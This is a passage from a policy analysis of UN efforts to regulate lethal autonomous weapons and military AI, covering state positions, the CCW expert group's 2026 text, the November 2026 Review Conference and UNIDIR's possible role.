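The ICRC is even more flexible outside autonomous weapons. On military AI in general, it starts from existing law and asks where further "legal, policy or operational measures" may be necessary. In its statement at the First Committee, it also urged governments to act on the voluntary declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities. Even on autonomous weapons, it reached its present position gradually. The ICRC (2022) acknowledges that for several years it called for international limits but left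 open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices.

Austria has not treated the two approaches as rivals either. It joined the United States and Belgium in sponsoring the UN General Assembly's 2024 draft resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which stressed the "responsible application" of AI. All this suggests that treaty supporters are content to use voluntary measures alongside law but object to them as a replacement for it.

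It is less clear how closely campaigners work with UNIDIR. The UN human rights office helped UNIDIR develop its framework for industry, and Geiss was once a legal adviser at the ICRC, but neither fact shows that campaigners rely on UNIDIR's research or speak at its events. The Forum's open invitation to civil society does not show that they have accepted it.

On the Centre's page, Geiss asks whether "we" are going to let machines "target and kill humans". The ICRC's proposed ban would forbid this. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes António Guterres, the Secretary-General who appointed Geiss, as calling such killing without human control "morally repugnant" and saying that international law must ban it. It would be odd for Geiss, as UNIDIR's Director, to ask the question so bluntly if the aim were to keep it off the agenda. However, Geiss does not answer it on that page, and a campaigner might welcome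 the question and still dislike the preference for dialogue that Geiss expressed in Beijing.

### Whether a research institute could delay a treaty

The obvious reply to the substitution argument is that a research institute cannot block or delay a treaty. UNIDIR also describes its work as support for the negotiations on autonomous weapons. Past failures also had other causes. After the 2021 Review Conference, more than four years before the Centre opened, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, for using the consensus rule to hold up the majority. Governments willing to block a text openly do not need a UNIDIR guideline as an excuse.

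This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Centre could stop a treaty by itself, but a weaker answer to the worry about incentives, because a guideline can make inaction look respectable without a vote. Undecided governments are probably more open to this effect than determined opponents. Even if UNIDIR did not intend it, a foreign ministry with a new national strategy, trained staff and a place in the Forum might feel that it had done its part and put less effort into the treaty talks.

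A SIPRI researcher argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the choice between a treaty and nothing is "more apparent than real", because policymakers are weighing treaties, political commitments and continued dialogue. This is a fair description of the debate, but if governments can choose among several options, the reluctant ones may choose the weakest.

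So far there is little sign that voluntary work has drawn undecided governments away from negotiations. According to Varella, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session, after three years in which summits and guidelines on military AI had multiplied. Support might have grown faster without them, but it still grew. The increase came before the Centre opened, so it is not evidence of the Centre's own effect. Measuring that effect would require checking whether governments that use its guidance and training become less willing to negotiate than similar governments that do not.

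## The case against new binding rules

Some governments don't want a treaty on autonomous weapons, or don't want one yet. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of such talks. Their reasons, and the rather different views of India and China, are clearest in the First Committee's session of November 2025, where delegations explained their votes on two resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI as a whole.

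### Where the five governments stand

Russia's objections are the broadest. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), the Russian delegate argued that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no updating, and opposed any "artificial bans" on developing or using them. Russia had also voted against the previous year's resolution, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

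The United States objects above all to the UN's involvement. In its *Explanation of vote* on the military AI resolution, it promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would eventually lead to centralised control over the technology and over American forces, and it offered to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

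Israel voted against the autonomous weapons resolution for a narrower reason. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate complained that the text implied the expert group's work would lead to a legal framework, which was not the group's mandate. Israel wanted the group to continue its discussions, and in that statement it neither ruled out nor asked for a treaty.

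China abstained, but its position is closer to that of treaty supporters than the abstention suggests. It wants states to agree on the defining characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons and then negotiate a legally binding instrument on that basis.

India (2025) voted in favour. It prefers the CCW as the forum, and it noted that the expert group was drafting elements of an instrument without prejudging whether it would be binding. On landmines, India abstained on a resolution supporting the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but it belongs to the CCW protocol that limits their use. It values that protocol for taking account of the defence needs of states with long borders. By analogy, India might join a CCW protocol that regulates autonomous weapons and refuse one that bans them, but it has not said so.

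Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records 156 votes in favour of the autonomous weapons resolution, 5 against and 8 abstentions. No state voted against the paragraph on risks such as an arms race or escalation, but five voted against the paragraph that Russia read as an attempt to start treaty negotiations. The opponents were therefore willing to let the Assembly describe the dangers but not point towards a treaty. The numbers had barely changed a year later, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

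### Whether existing law is enough

The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take precautions. A commander who launches a weapon that cannot be used in line with these duties already breaks the law. Russia's delegation concluded from this that autonomous weapons need no special rules.

A stronger version of Russia's argument is that general duties apply to weapons nobody has invented yet, while detailed limits on time or area could be out of date within a few years. A list of prohibitions may also encourage military lawyers to treat anything not on it as lawful.

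The best reply is that general law doesn't specify how much human control is enough. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search 50 square kilometres for six hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. The law requires the officer to take feasible precautions, but it sets no maximum area or time and leaves open whether the officer must be able to call the drone back. Two armies could interpret the same duty very differently. Egypt's delegate made a related point about military AI at the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), asking states to define judgement and control clearly. The ICRC also warned in September 2026 about the "unconstrained development and use" of autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

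Governments sceptical of the resolutions disagree about whether existing law applies in full. Iran, which abstained on both, called it premature to claim that international law, including the law of war, fully applies to AI. If Iran means this, a treaty could close at least one gap.

States also disagree about human rights law. Russia's delegate said that it applies only in peacetime. India does not accept obligations under it in armed conflict, and the United States rejected any mention of it in the military AI resolution. But the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found in 1996 and again in 2004 that human rights protections do not simply end when a war begins. Treaty supporters may not need this point, though, and Human Rights Watch was willing to leave it for the negotiations.

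Russia also rejects ethics as a ground for new law, arguing that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience are not sufficient reason for further restrictions (Acheson, 2025, *Tech Won't Save Us*). Russia and the campaigners disagree about values here, so more research is unlikely to settle the dispute.

### Unsettled definitions

China's main complaint about the 2025 resolution was that it dropped the element of lethality and so confused lethal autonomous weapons with autonomous weapons in general. Iran also objected to the wider scope. Depending on the definition, a treaty on "lethal" systems might not cover a drone that finds and attacks radar stations by itself, because its target is equipment, even though it may kill the crew.

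There is a good case for settling the definition first, because a state that signs a treaty needs to know which of its weapons it must change or scrap. Armed forces have used automatic defences against missiles for decades without much controversy. A vague definition could cover these by accident, or let each government decide that its own systems fall outside it.

Treaty supporters can answer that states normally settle definitions through negotiation. They can now also point to the set of elements. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on this text, which defines lethal autonomous weapons. A state could accept a working definition in a non-binding text and still dispute the same words in a treaty. But China's condition for negotiating is closer to being met than it was in 2025, and it is now harder to argue that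 nobody knows what the talks are about.

If a binding treaty narrowly defined autonomous weapons as those in which no human could intervene at any stage, it would exclude almost any system with an off switch. China could support such a treaty, but it would require few armies to change anything.

### Claims of greater precision

Russia's delegate told the First Committee that autonomous weapons could do their tasks better than human operators and make errors and miscalculations less likely. This is probably the sceptics' most serious moral argument. Soldiers who are tired or afraid shoot the wrong people, and some kill out of revenge. A machine does not fear for its life, so its designers could make it wait for clearer evidence before it fires. If such weapons did kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

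So far this is a claim about what the weapons could do, and Russia gave no figures for it in the debate. Software may learn to recognise a tank reliably, but judging whether a person is surrendering, wounded or carrying a tool instead of a rifle depends on context. A fault in a program can also recur in every drone that runs it, unlike a single frightened soldier's mistake. Acheson argues that the risks are inherent in the technology and do not come only from misuse, because developers can unintentionally build bias into algorithms.

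The precision argument is also weaker against the rules being proposed than against a total ban. The ICRC's proposal would allow autonomous weapons that attack objects such as tanks, and it would not stop an army from using AI to help a human aim more accurately. To use the argument against the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons, Russia would have to show that machines choose human targets better than people assisted by the same technology do.

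### Rules that only some would follow

A treaty might restrain the states that obey it and leave the others with an advantage. The United States came close to this argument in the First Committee's 2025 debate on weapons in space, so applying it to military AI is an inference. The US delegate called a draft treaty on space weapons a failure because it did not define such a weapon and had no mechanism to ensure compliance. In a joint statement, the United States, France and the United Kingdom said that a single binding instrument of this kind would increase insecurity. They also pointed out that Russia was sponsoring a pledge not to be the first to put weapons in orbit while possibly planning to put a nuclear weapon there.

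The problem could be worse for autonomous weapons. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for an operator's approval may depend on a few lines of software, which its owner could change overnight. The temptation to cheat would also be strong, because a drone that needs permission to attack becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio link, unlike one that can choose its own target. A government that expected its rival to remove the safeguard in wartime would be reluctant to give up the option itself.

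Treaty supporters can reply that most of the law of war, including the protocol on blinding lasers, has no inspectors. Voluntary measures are no easier to verify than a treaty, so the difficulty of verification is no reason to prefer them. A treaty would at least allow states to accuse a violator of breaking the law, and it would bind suppliers and allies in the countries that joined. But blinding lasers were never central to how armies fight, and autonomous drones may become so. The argument about compliance is a serious objection to broad limits on autonomy, and treaty supporters have not fully answered it.

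### The choice of forum

Russia calls the CCW the only optimal forum because it balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests and includes the states that matter most in this field. It warned that moving the subject elsewhere would undermine the expert group, and it saw no added value in the General Assembly's 2025 consultations in New York. China, India and Israel also prefer the CCW.

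Many governments that are friendlier to new rules also want negotiations kept within the CCW. The United Kingdom spoke for a group of fifteen, including Japan, Canada, Australia and Sweden, which insisted that any negotiations take place there and not prejudge the outcome. A treaty without the main military powers would leave most of the relevant weapons untouched, and a second forum might tempt each side to wait for better terms instead of compromising in the CCW.

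The obvious weakness is the consensus rule, which gives a government that accepts no other forum a veto over the whole subject. According to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), Russia held up the November talks in the forum it had praised. The resolution was also less hostile to the expert group than Russia claimed, since the UN General Assembly described the group's draft in it as a "significant milestone".

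The United States goes further than Russia and rejects any UN attempt to control military AI. It argues that national rules work, and says its armed forces were the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. A department that uses the technology can revise such rules, or weaken them, much faster than 193 governments can amend a treaty.

The alarm about centralised control seems out of proportion to the resolution. Its main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, for which the UN Secretariat estimated extra costs of about $78,000. The Netherlands, one of the two main sponsors, described a gradual process with no fixed endpoint. This was meant to reassure, but it may not reassure a government that already suspects the UN of wanting to govern AI.

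### How the Centre looks from these positions

None of the five governments appears to have commented on the Centre by name. The closest to direct criticism was a US statement on 6 November 2025, seven months before the launch. Explaining its votes on the UN's disarmament bodies, the US delegation dissociated itself from references to UNIDIR in two resolutions. It said it did not believe UNIDIR's contributions were always helpful and wanted states to take a "hard look" at whether they justified the resources. The statement did not mention UNIDIR's work on AI, and the United States was still one of the institute's donors that year.

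This suggests, though only weakly, that the United States would have a mixed view of the Centre. The Centre cannot create obligations, so it does not threaten American sovereignty. But it is a new platform inside the UN, and the United States prefers to discuss military AI elsewhere. In the same session, the United States said that the UN has no operational role in cybersecurity capacity building beyond facilitating voluntary mechanisms. By that standard, it might accept the Centre's courses as long as other donors pay for them.

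Russia might dislike some of the Centre's content more than its legal status. It voted against the military AI resolution partly because it regards "responsible use" as a Western idea whose criteria, such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy", are not in the law of war. UNIDIR uses similar language in its guidelines for responsible industry behaviour. Russia also objects to companies and campaigners taking part in these debates on an equal footing with states, and the Centre's Forum is open to both. But a Russian diplomat spoke at UNIDIR's June conference and Russia helps fund the institute, so it evidently sees some use in engaging with it.

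The other three probably have less reason to object. China praised UNIDIR's research and dialogue in 2025. Israel wants "informed discussions" in the expert group, and in the cybersecurity debate it supported politically neutral training that responds to states' requests. India has not objected to UNIDIR in its explanations of vote, and the Centre does not compete with the CCW as a place to negotiate.

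The United States and Russia voted against even a non-binding resolution on military AI, which complicates the fear that governments opposed to a treaty will welcome voluntary work as a substitute for one. The United States cites its own national policy as the alternative to international rules and does not need UNIDIR's guidance for that purpose. Governments that like voluntary principles and have not committed themselves to a treaty would have more use for the Centre's work as an alternative. South Korea, for example, co-wrote the resolution, promotes principles for responsible use, and belongs to the British-led group that would negotiate on autonomous weapons only in the CCW.

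## What has held up the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014 without adopting a binding rule. Whether the Centre could help depends on how much of the delay comes from delegations' lack of knowledge rather than from disagreement. Autumn 2026 offers good evidence on this, because the expert group reached consensus on some of its hardest technical points in September, and the same governments had to decide in November what to do with the result.

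### From informal meetings to a draft text

The CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, at first only for discussion. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the parties. In 2016 the parties created the expert group at the Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting held about every five years. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which have no legal force.

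The later mandates changed a few words at a time. In 2021, the parties asked the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Almost anything could count as a measure, including an exchange of good practice. In 2023, they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument is a document that states adopt or join, so this was a step towards rules. But the parties added that the group should not prejudge the instrument's nature, which left open whether it would be a treaty or a political declaration.

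The 2023 mandate was the group's first to last three years. The parties wanted the work finished before the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The work took until September 2026. The group met formally for ten days in each of the three years, and in den Bosch also held many informal consultations. From late 2024, delegations worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as they commented on it. Forty-two states jointly announced in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

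The chair, in den Bosch, kept the group away from the question of what should come next. According to a United Nations transcript of the March 2026 session, the chair did not intend to discuss arrangements for the period after September and wanted delegations to concentrate on substance until the end. Opening the final session, in den Bosch described the group's task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" than its mandate (United Nations, 2026). Avoiding the question was probably sensible, because an argument over a treaty could have used up the remaining days. It also allowed delegations to agree on a text without agreeing on its purpose, which was left to a conference due to last five days.

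### What a single objection can do

Under the consensus rule, if one delegation objects to a text, the chair has to change it, drop the disputed part or go without a decision. The expert group (the GGE on LAWS) also treated its text as a package. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore withhold consent to the whole report until the others removed one sentence, without having to persuade anyone that the sentence was wrong.

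Every party has the same formal veto, but it is more useful to a government that is content to have no new rules. If Russia blocks a report, the law stays as it is, which is what Russia wants. Austria would also leave the law unchanged by blocking a report it considered too weak, and the group's mandate may run out as well. Treaty supporters therefore have a reason to accept deletions they could have stopped.

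Something like this seems to have happened in the expert group's last week. The parties met the following week to prepare for the Review Conference. According to a machine transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute to a text the group had developed over three years. Austria joined the consensus anyway.

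A government can also join a consensus while putting on record a narrow reading of what it has accepted. Türkiye did so on 4 September, the group's last day, according to a United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that the elements created no new obligations, that "must" in the text referred only to duties a state already had, and that the references to control did not require constant direct human control. Türkiye also repeated its position that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument. In den Bosch agreed to put the statement on the record, and the group adopted its report later that day.

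The rule also covers procedure, so a dispute over an agenda can stop a meeting before anyone discusses weapons. Even without such a dispute, the parties have sometimes shown little interest in debate. Their annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. Yet 44 states had submitted a paper to that meeting in favour of moving to negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots.

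### What governments agreed in September

The set of elements begins with a definition, which diplomats call a "characterization" because they have kept the right to change it. The December 2025 draft defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still meets this definition if an operator sets the parameters of the target. For example, if an officer tells a drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the drone still counts as autonomous because it selects which tank to attack.

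The final version also defines these weapons by what they can do. According to the United Nations transcript, before the group adopted the text, in den Bosch read out an interpretation stating that the words "is capable of" govern the definition, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Under a definition based on purpose, a manufacturer could describe a drone as a remotely controlled weapon with an autonomous mode for emergencies, and argue that no rule on autonomous weapons applied to it.

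The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which marks an exception. A weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation for it to strike. It falls inside if they have chosen only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which ones to attack. The distinction is fairly clear in principle, but it could be harder to apply if a formation splits up or other vehicles join it after the launch.

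Colombia and Ireland wanted future work to take account of the chair's interpretation as well as the text, which suggests that they did not think the text was clear enough on its own. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", a question that could fairly be asked about the whole report.

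As in den Bosch summarised it for the United Nations meeting, the rest of the text has four main parts:

- it affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons, and sets out related prohibitions and regulations;
- it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and describes how people exercise them;
- it lists ways to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect;
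- it includes measures on responsibility and accountability, which humans cannot transfer to a machine.

A week after the report was adopted, delegations disagreed about how much its text prohibited. France found "clear prohibitions" in it, and Spain was satisfied that it combined prohibitions with regulations, the two-part structure that many governments had wanted from the start. Brazil thought the language on prohibitions had become weaker, and Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect the two-part structure.

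### The wording that delegations gave up

A comparison of the December 2025 draft with what delegations said about the adopted report shows where the main changes were.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibits use if the effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | No such prohibition |
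| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Changes during a mission | The system must not significantly change its mission parameters without a human | Left out |
| Changes to the weapon | A new legal review after any modification with a significant impact on targeting or effects | Left out |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" as part of human control | Left out |

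The ban on unpredictable weapons is probably the greatest loss. According to the ICRC, it had broad support throughout the group's three years. It was a modest rule, since the draft tied it to what the law of war already requires. Russia's delegate repeated at the same meeting that this law applies fully to such weapons. A government that accepts this should in principle be able to accept the rule, so the objection was more likely about putting a prohibition in writing than about its content.

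In the draft phrase about the human role, "human" described both judgement and control, but in the adopted phrase it describes only judgement. The US delegation had refused the term "human control" in March, and may well have agreed to the text because of the new word order. The United States later praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. Russia was willing to call human control an important element but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods, which would let a state accept the term without committing itself to much.

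The words "predictability", "reliability" and "traceability" are not in the December 2025 draft, which refers instead to effects that users can adequately anticipate. Brazil's delegate nevertheless recalled references to them in all the previous versions of the text. Ireland placed them in the chair's draft of 5 June 2026, which means treaty supporters had held this wording for three months when they lost it. They also lost much of the older idea behind predictability.

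The ICRC called the report a "missed opportunity". In its view, the group affirmed that people must keep control and judgement over the use of force, but mostly restated general principles instead of turning them into specific guidance for those who develop and use the weapons. Like Human Rights Watch, the ICRC still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Positions before the Review Conference

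The group's report recommended that the parties consider and endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore circulated a paper listing the options, one of which was to extend the existing mandate.

Twenty-six states spoke on autonomous weapons at the United Nations preparatory meeting, and about half of them asked for a mandate to negotiate. Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland said that extending the existing mandate would not be enough. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW. The ICRC's representative stressed that the old mandate was finished and that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument.

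Peru was in a delicate position because its ambassador was due to chair the committee that would handle the issue in November. Its delegation wanted a mandate to turn the points of agreement into specific provisions and to decide which systems to prohibit and which to regulate. It also asked for something balanced enough to win the widest possible support, and did not insist on a treaty.

Britain, France and Germany all wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, and none made its support conditional on a treaty. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report and preserved the consensus behind it. France could accept a mandate for negotiations but was prepared to work on a different one that everyone could support. Germany spoke of deepening the work on a "meaningful instrument".

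The United States argued for more time and more expertise. It wanted further work on how existing law applies and on when and how states should review modified systems. It expected this work to need a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and perhaps subgroups on particular legal or technical issues. It also proposed a voluntary exchange of information among states about how they apply the law to these weapons, which it said would inform an instrument and be "beneficial on its own". India similarly asked for a forum where states could compare how they carry out the agreed elements at home.

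Panama came to nearly the opposite conclusion. If the parties did not agree to negotiate, its delegate suggested cutting the group's meetings to no more than five days, because it would only repeat the discussions of the previous ten years. More sessions make sense if delegations still have a lot to learn, but they mostly give more time to any governments that are unwilling to commit themselves.

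Panama also wanted to look at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a proposed new protocol. Supporters of negotiations may have had that majority, but such a conference would probably work by consensus too. Singapore's delegate also warned that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons.

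### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked adoption of its agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute concerned the outside expertise that observers such as the ICRC bring to the talks, not how a drone selects a target. A government that wants observers to have less influence can use the consensus rule to press for that.

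The conference, due to end on 20 November, ran into the early hours of 21 November. According to its president, the Swiss diplomat Julian Thöni, the 128 parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems over the next two years. Thöni told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", as reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The new phase is meant to establish which weapons the law of war can forbid and which it can regulate.

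The change of verb matters less than it may seem. In 2019 the General Assembly used "elaborate" in its mandate for the committee that later produced the UN convention on cybercrime, but that mandate named a convention as the goal. The parties to the CCW have named only an instrument, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they left open whether future measures would be legally binding. Two years of work could therefore lead to a protocol, a declaration, or a mixture of the two, which Switzerland had said it could accept.

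Even so, the decision goes further than the earlier ones. The parties asked for possible measures in 2021 and for elements of an instrument in 2023, and they have now asked for the instrument itself. This progress on the stated aim has taken five years.

Reactions were mostly negative. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and objected that it set no clear path to binding rules. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing" because the technology was "racing ahead". AFP reported that countries had opened a path to an agreement, while the Associated Press described a softened deal to extend discussions for two more years (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

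### How many states want binding rules

The various counts of state support measure different things. In October 2026, 163 states supported the First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons, up from 156 the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots. This is the largest count, but it reflects the weakest commitment, because a state can vote for the resolution without promising to join a treaty. India, for example, voted for the 2025 text and still speaks of continued deliberation.

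Automated Decision Research has counted 130 states that have at some point expressed general support for a legally binding instrument. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98 halfway through the Review Conference. The larger count has built up over years and includes states outside the CCW, so the difference does not necessarily mean that 32 states changed their minds.

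The most useful figure for the expert group is smaller still. By 4 September, 76 states had declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its text, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW (about 55 per cent). But they had supported drafts discussed between May 2025 and the start of the final session, before the last round of deletions. Many of them still called the weaker text a good enough basis after those deletions.

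Under the consensus rule, this majority of the parties could not even choose the verb.

### Technical and political obstacles

In October 2025, Mei Ching Liu, an analyst in Singapore, wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that key disagreements included how to define these weapons and how to ensure human control (Liu, 2025). Liu thought that the group might well fail to reach consensus, and that even if it succeeded, states might not start to negotiate a binding instrument until after 2026.

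The group did reach consensus on both difficult subjects within a year. Liu's other warning has proved more accurate, because governments still have not agreed to negotiate binding rules. This is the strongest evidence in the record that the talks lack agreement more than they lack knowledge. If confusion about the definition had been the main obstacle, settling it in September should have made the November decision much easier. Instead, delegations argued past the deadline over whether they were negotiating.

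The group may have reached consensus on the definition because the wording is loose enough for everyone to accept, which would weaken the evidence and leave the technical problem unsolved. The United States attributed the long delay partly to how fast the technology was advancing and partly to the difficulty of finding a definition that was neither too broad nor too narrow. Both difficulties are real, but governments also have a stake in how broad the definition is, since each knows which of its own weapons a broad one would cover.

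The legal review of modified weapons is the best example of a problem that is at least partly technical. States already check whether they can lawfully use new weapons. Software makes this harder, because a weapon that passed its review in January may have new target-recognition software by March. Fully reviewing every update would be slow and expensive, but the original approval would become meaningless if no updates were reviewed. The December draft required a review if a change had a "significant impact" on targeting or effects, but it did not explain how to measure significance. France and the United States both said the subject needs more expert work, and Norway accepted that some of the missing measures were not ready in time.

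Ireland, by contrast, saw the omission as removing something useful. The two accounts are compatible, because a government that doesn't want a new duty can point to details that really are unsettled and has no reason to settle them quickly. Delegates could have adopted the general principle in September and left the threshold for later, as they did with the definition. They didn't, so politics probably played some part in the deletion.

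Other unresolved points also combine technical and political questions. Engineers can estimate how often a system will misidentify a vehicle in fog, and researchers can test how much time an operator needs to notice an error and stop an attack. Governments have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and whether the law should guarantee operators the time they need.

Some obstacles are almost entirely political:

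- whether the instrument should be legally binding;
- whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people;
- whether ethics is a valid ground for a rule;
- whether observers should have the rights that Russia disputed;
- whether states or an agreed text should determine what human control requires.

The main delegations appear to understand each other well on these points. They have repeated their positions for years, and the reasons Russia and the United States give for resisting new rules do not depend on a lack of research.

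Figures on who speaks in the expert group give some support to the other explanation. According to Automated Decision Research, 49 of the 128 parties spoke in March 2026, either for themselves or for a group. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. A minority that opposes such an instrument therefore has a strong presence in the detailed drafting, while most parties say little or nothing.

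Delegations can stay quiet for several reasons. The African Group made statements on behalf of its members, and a small delegation may be satisfied to let Brazil or Austria speak. But some delegations probably stay quiet because they lack specialists, and more training could bring them into the drafting. Training would be less likely to change the final outcome, because many of the quieter states already support a treaty and the consensus rule prevents them from outvoting the states that don't.

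### UNIDIR's part so far and the sessions of 2027

UNIDIR says that its work on autonomous weapons informs the CCW talks, but it is hard to trace any particular phrase in the set of elements to one of its studies. When governments discussed the report in September, in den Bosch credited the United Nations, the ICRC, civil society and academics with bringing in expertise. Many delegations thanked the CCW's support unit and some mentioned the UN's disarmament office, but none singled out UNIDIR. This is weak evidence about UNIDIR's influence either way, since diplomats rarely credit the research they use.

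The new mandate gives the Centre a better opportunity than it had in 2026. The talks will continue in 2027 with an existing text, and several governments have listed what they think it lacks. France named reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, the technical side of testing, and accountability in practice. All four fall within the Centre's remit.

On modified systems, the Centre could ask military lawyers and engineers from different countries which of several realistic software updates should lead to a new review. If they mostly agreed, delegations could use their answers to start defining a threshold. If not, the exercise would at least show where they disagreed. On the definition, the Centre could apply the chair's interpretation to difficult cases, such as the formation that splits up after launch, and find out whether governments classify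 the same weapon in the same way. Small delegations could use the results without employing their own engineers.

Norway suggested bringing such work into the talks by holding additional meetings of specialists where necessary, as negotiators did in the early 2000s when they discussed explosive remnants of war, the unexploded munitions left after fighting. The American idea of subgroups is similar. The Centre could supply background papers or exercises in either arrangement, but it would not be the only candidate. The ICRC offered its legal expertise at the September meeting, and the Institute for Global Negotiations offered advice on how to run the process.

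The voluntary exchange of national practice, which the United States and India both want, would suit the Centre even better, since UNIDIR already maintains an online database of AI policies. It also carries the greatest risk of becoming a substitute for the UN talks. Reports on how armies supervise their drones could help negotiators write a common rule. But if the United States and others came to see the exchange as enough, states could spend two years of meetings on these reports without deciding the instrument's legal force.

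Work on modified weapons would give a clearer result, because the United States itself has said the group needs more time on that subject. If delegations received a workable threshold in 2027 and the United States accepted a rule based on it, expertise would have removed a real obstacle. If the United States still refused, it would be hard to attribute the refusal to a lack of knowledge.

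## Whether wider military AI has a UN forum of its own

Governments can discuss autonomous weapons in the expert group, which has another two years of work ahead of it. They have had no similar group for the rest of military AI, such as programs that suggest targets to officers or plans to commanders. The General Assembly has moved gradually towards creating one since 2024, and UNIDIR opened the Centre during that process. The Centre might keep attention on the subject between UN meetings until states create a forum, or it might make a forum seem less necessary to them.

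### Two resolutions and a report

South Korea and the Netherlands have led all the Assembly's resolutions on military AI as a whole. The First Committee adopted the first on 6 November 2024 with "overwhelming support", according to the Korean Mission to the UN (*First resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024). It became resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military uses of AI and recognised the need to harness the benefits while minimising the risks. Its main practical result was a written consultation, in which governments and others sent their views to the Secretary-General.

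The Secretary-General's report followed in June 2025. It covered the opportunities and challenges of military AI, existing and emerging "normative proposals", and possible next steps. Normative proposals are suggestions about how states should behave, including both treaties and voluntary codes. The report was useful as a catalogue, but because the consultation was written, states could submit their positions without having to defend them or respond to each other.

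Resolution 80/58 brought them together. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The United States, the leading military power, had supported the sponsors' first resolution in 2024 but opposed this second one.

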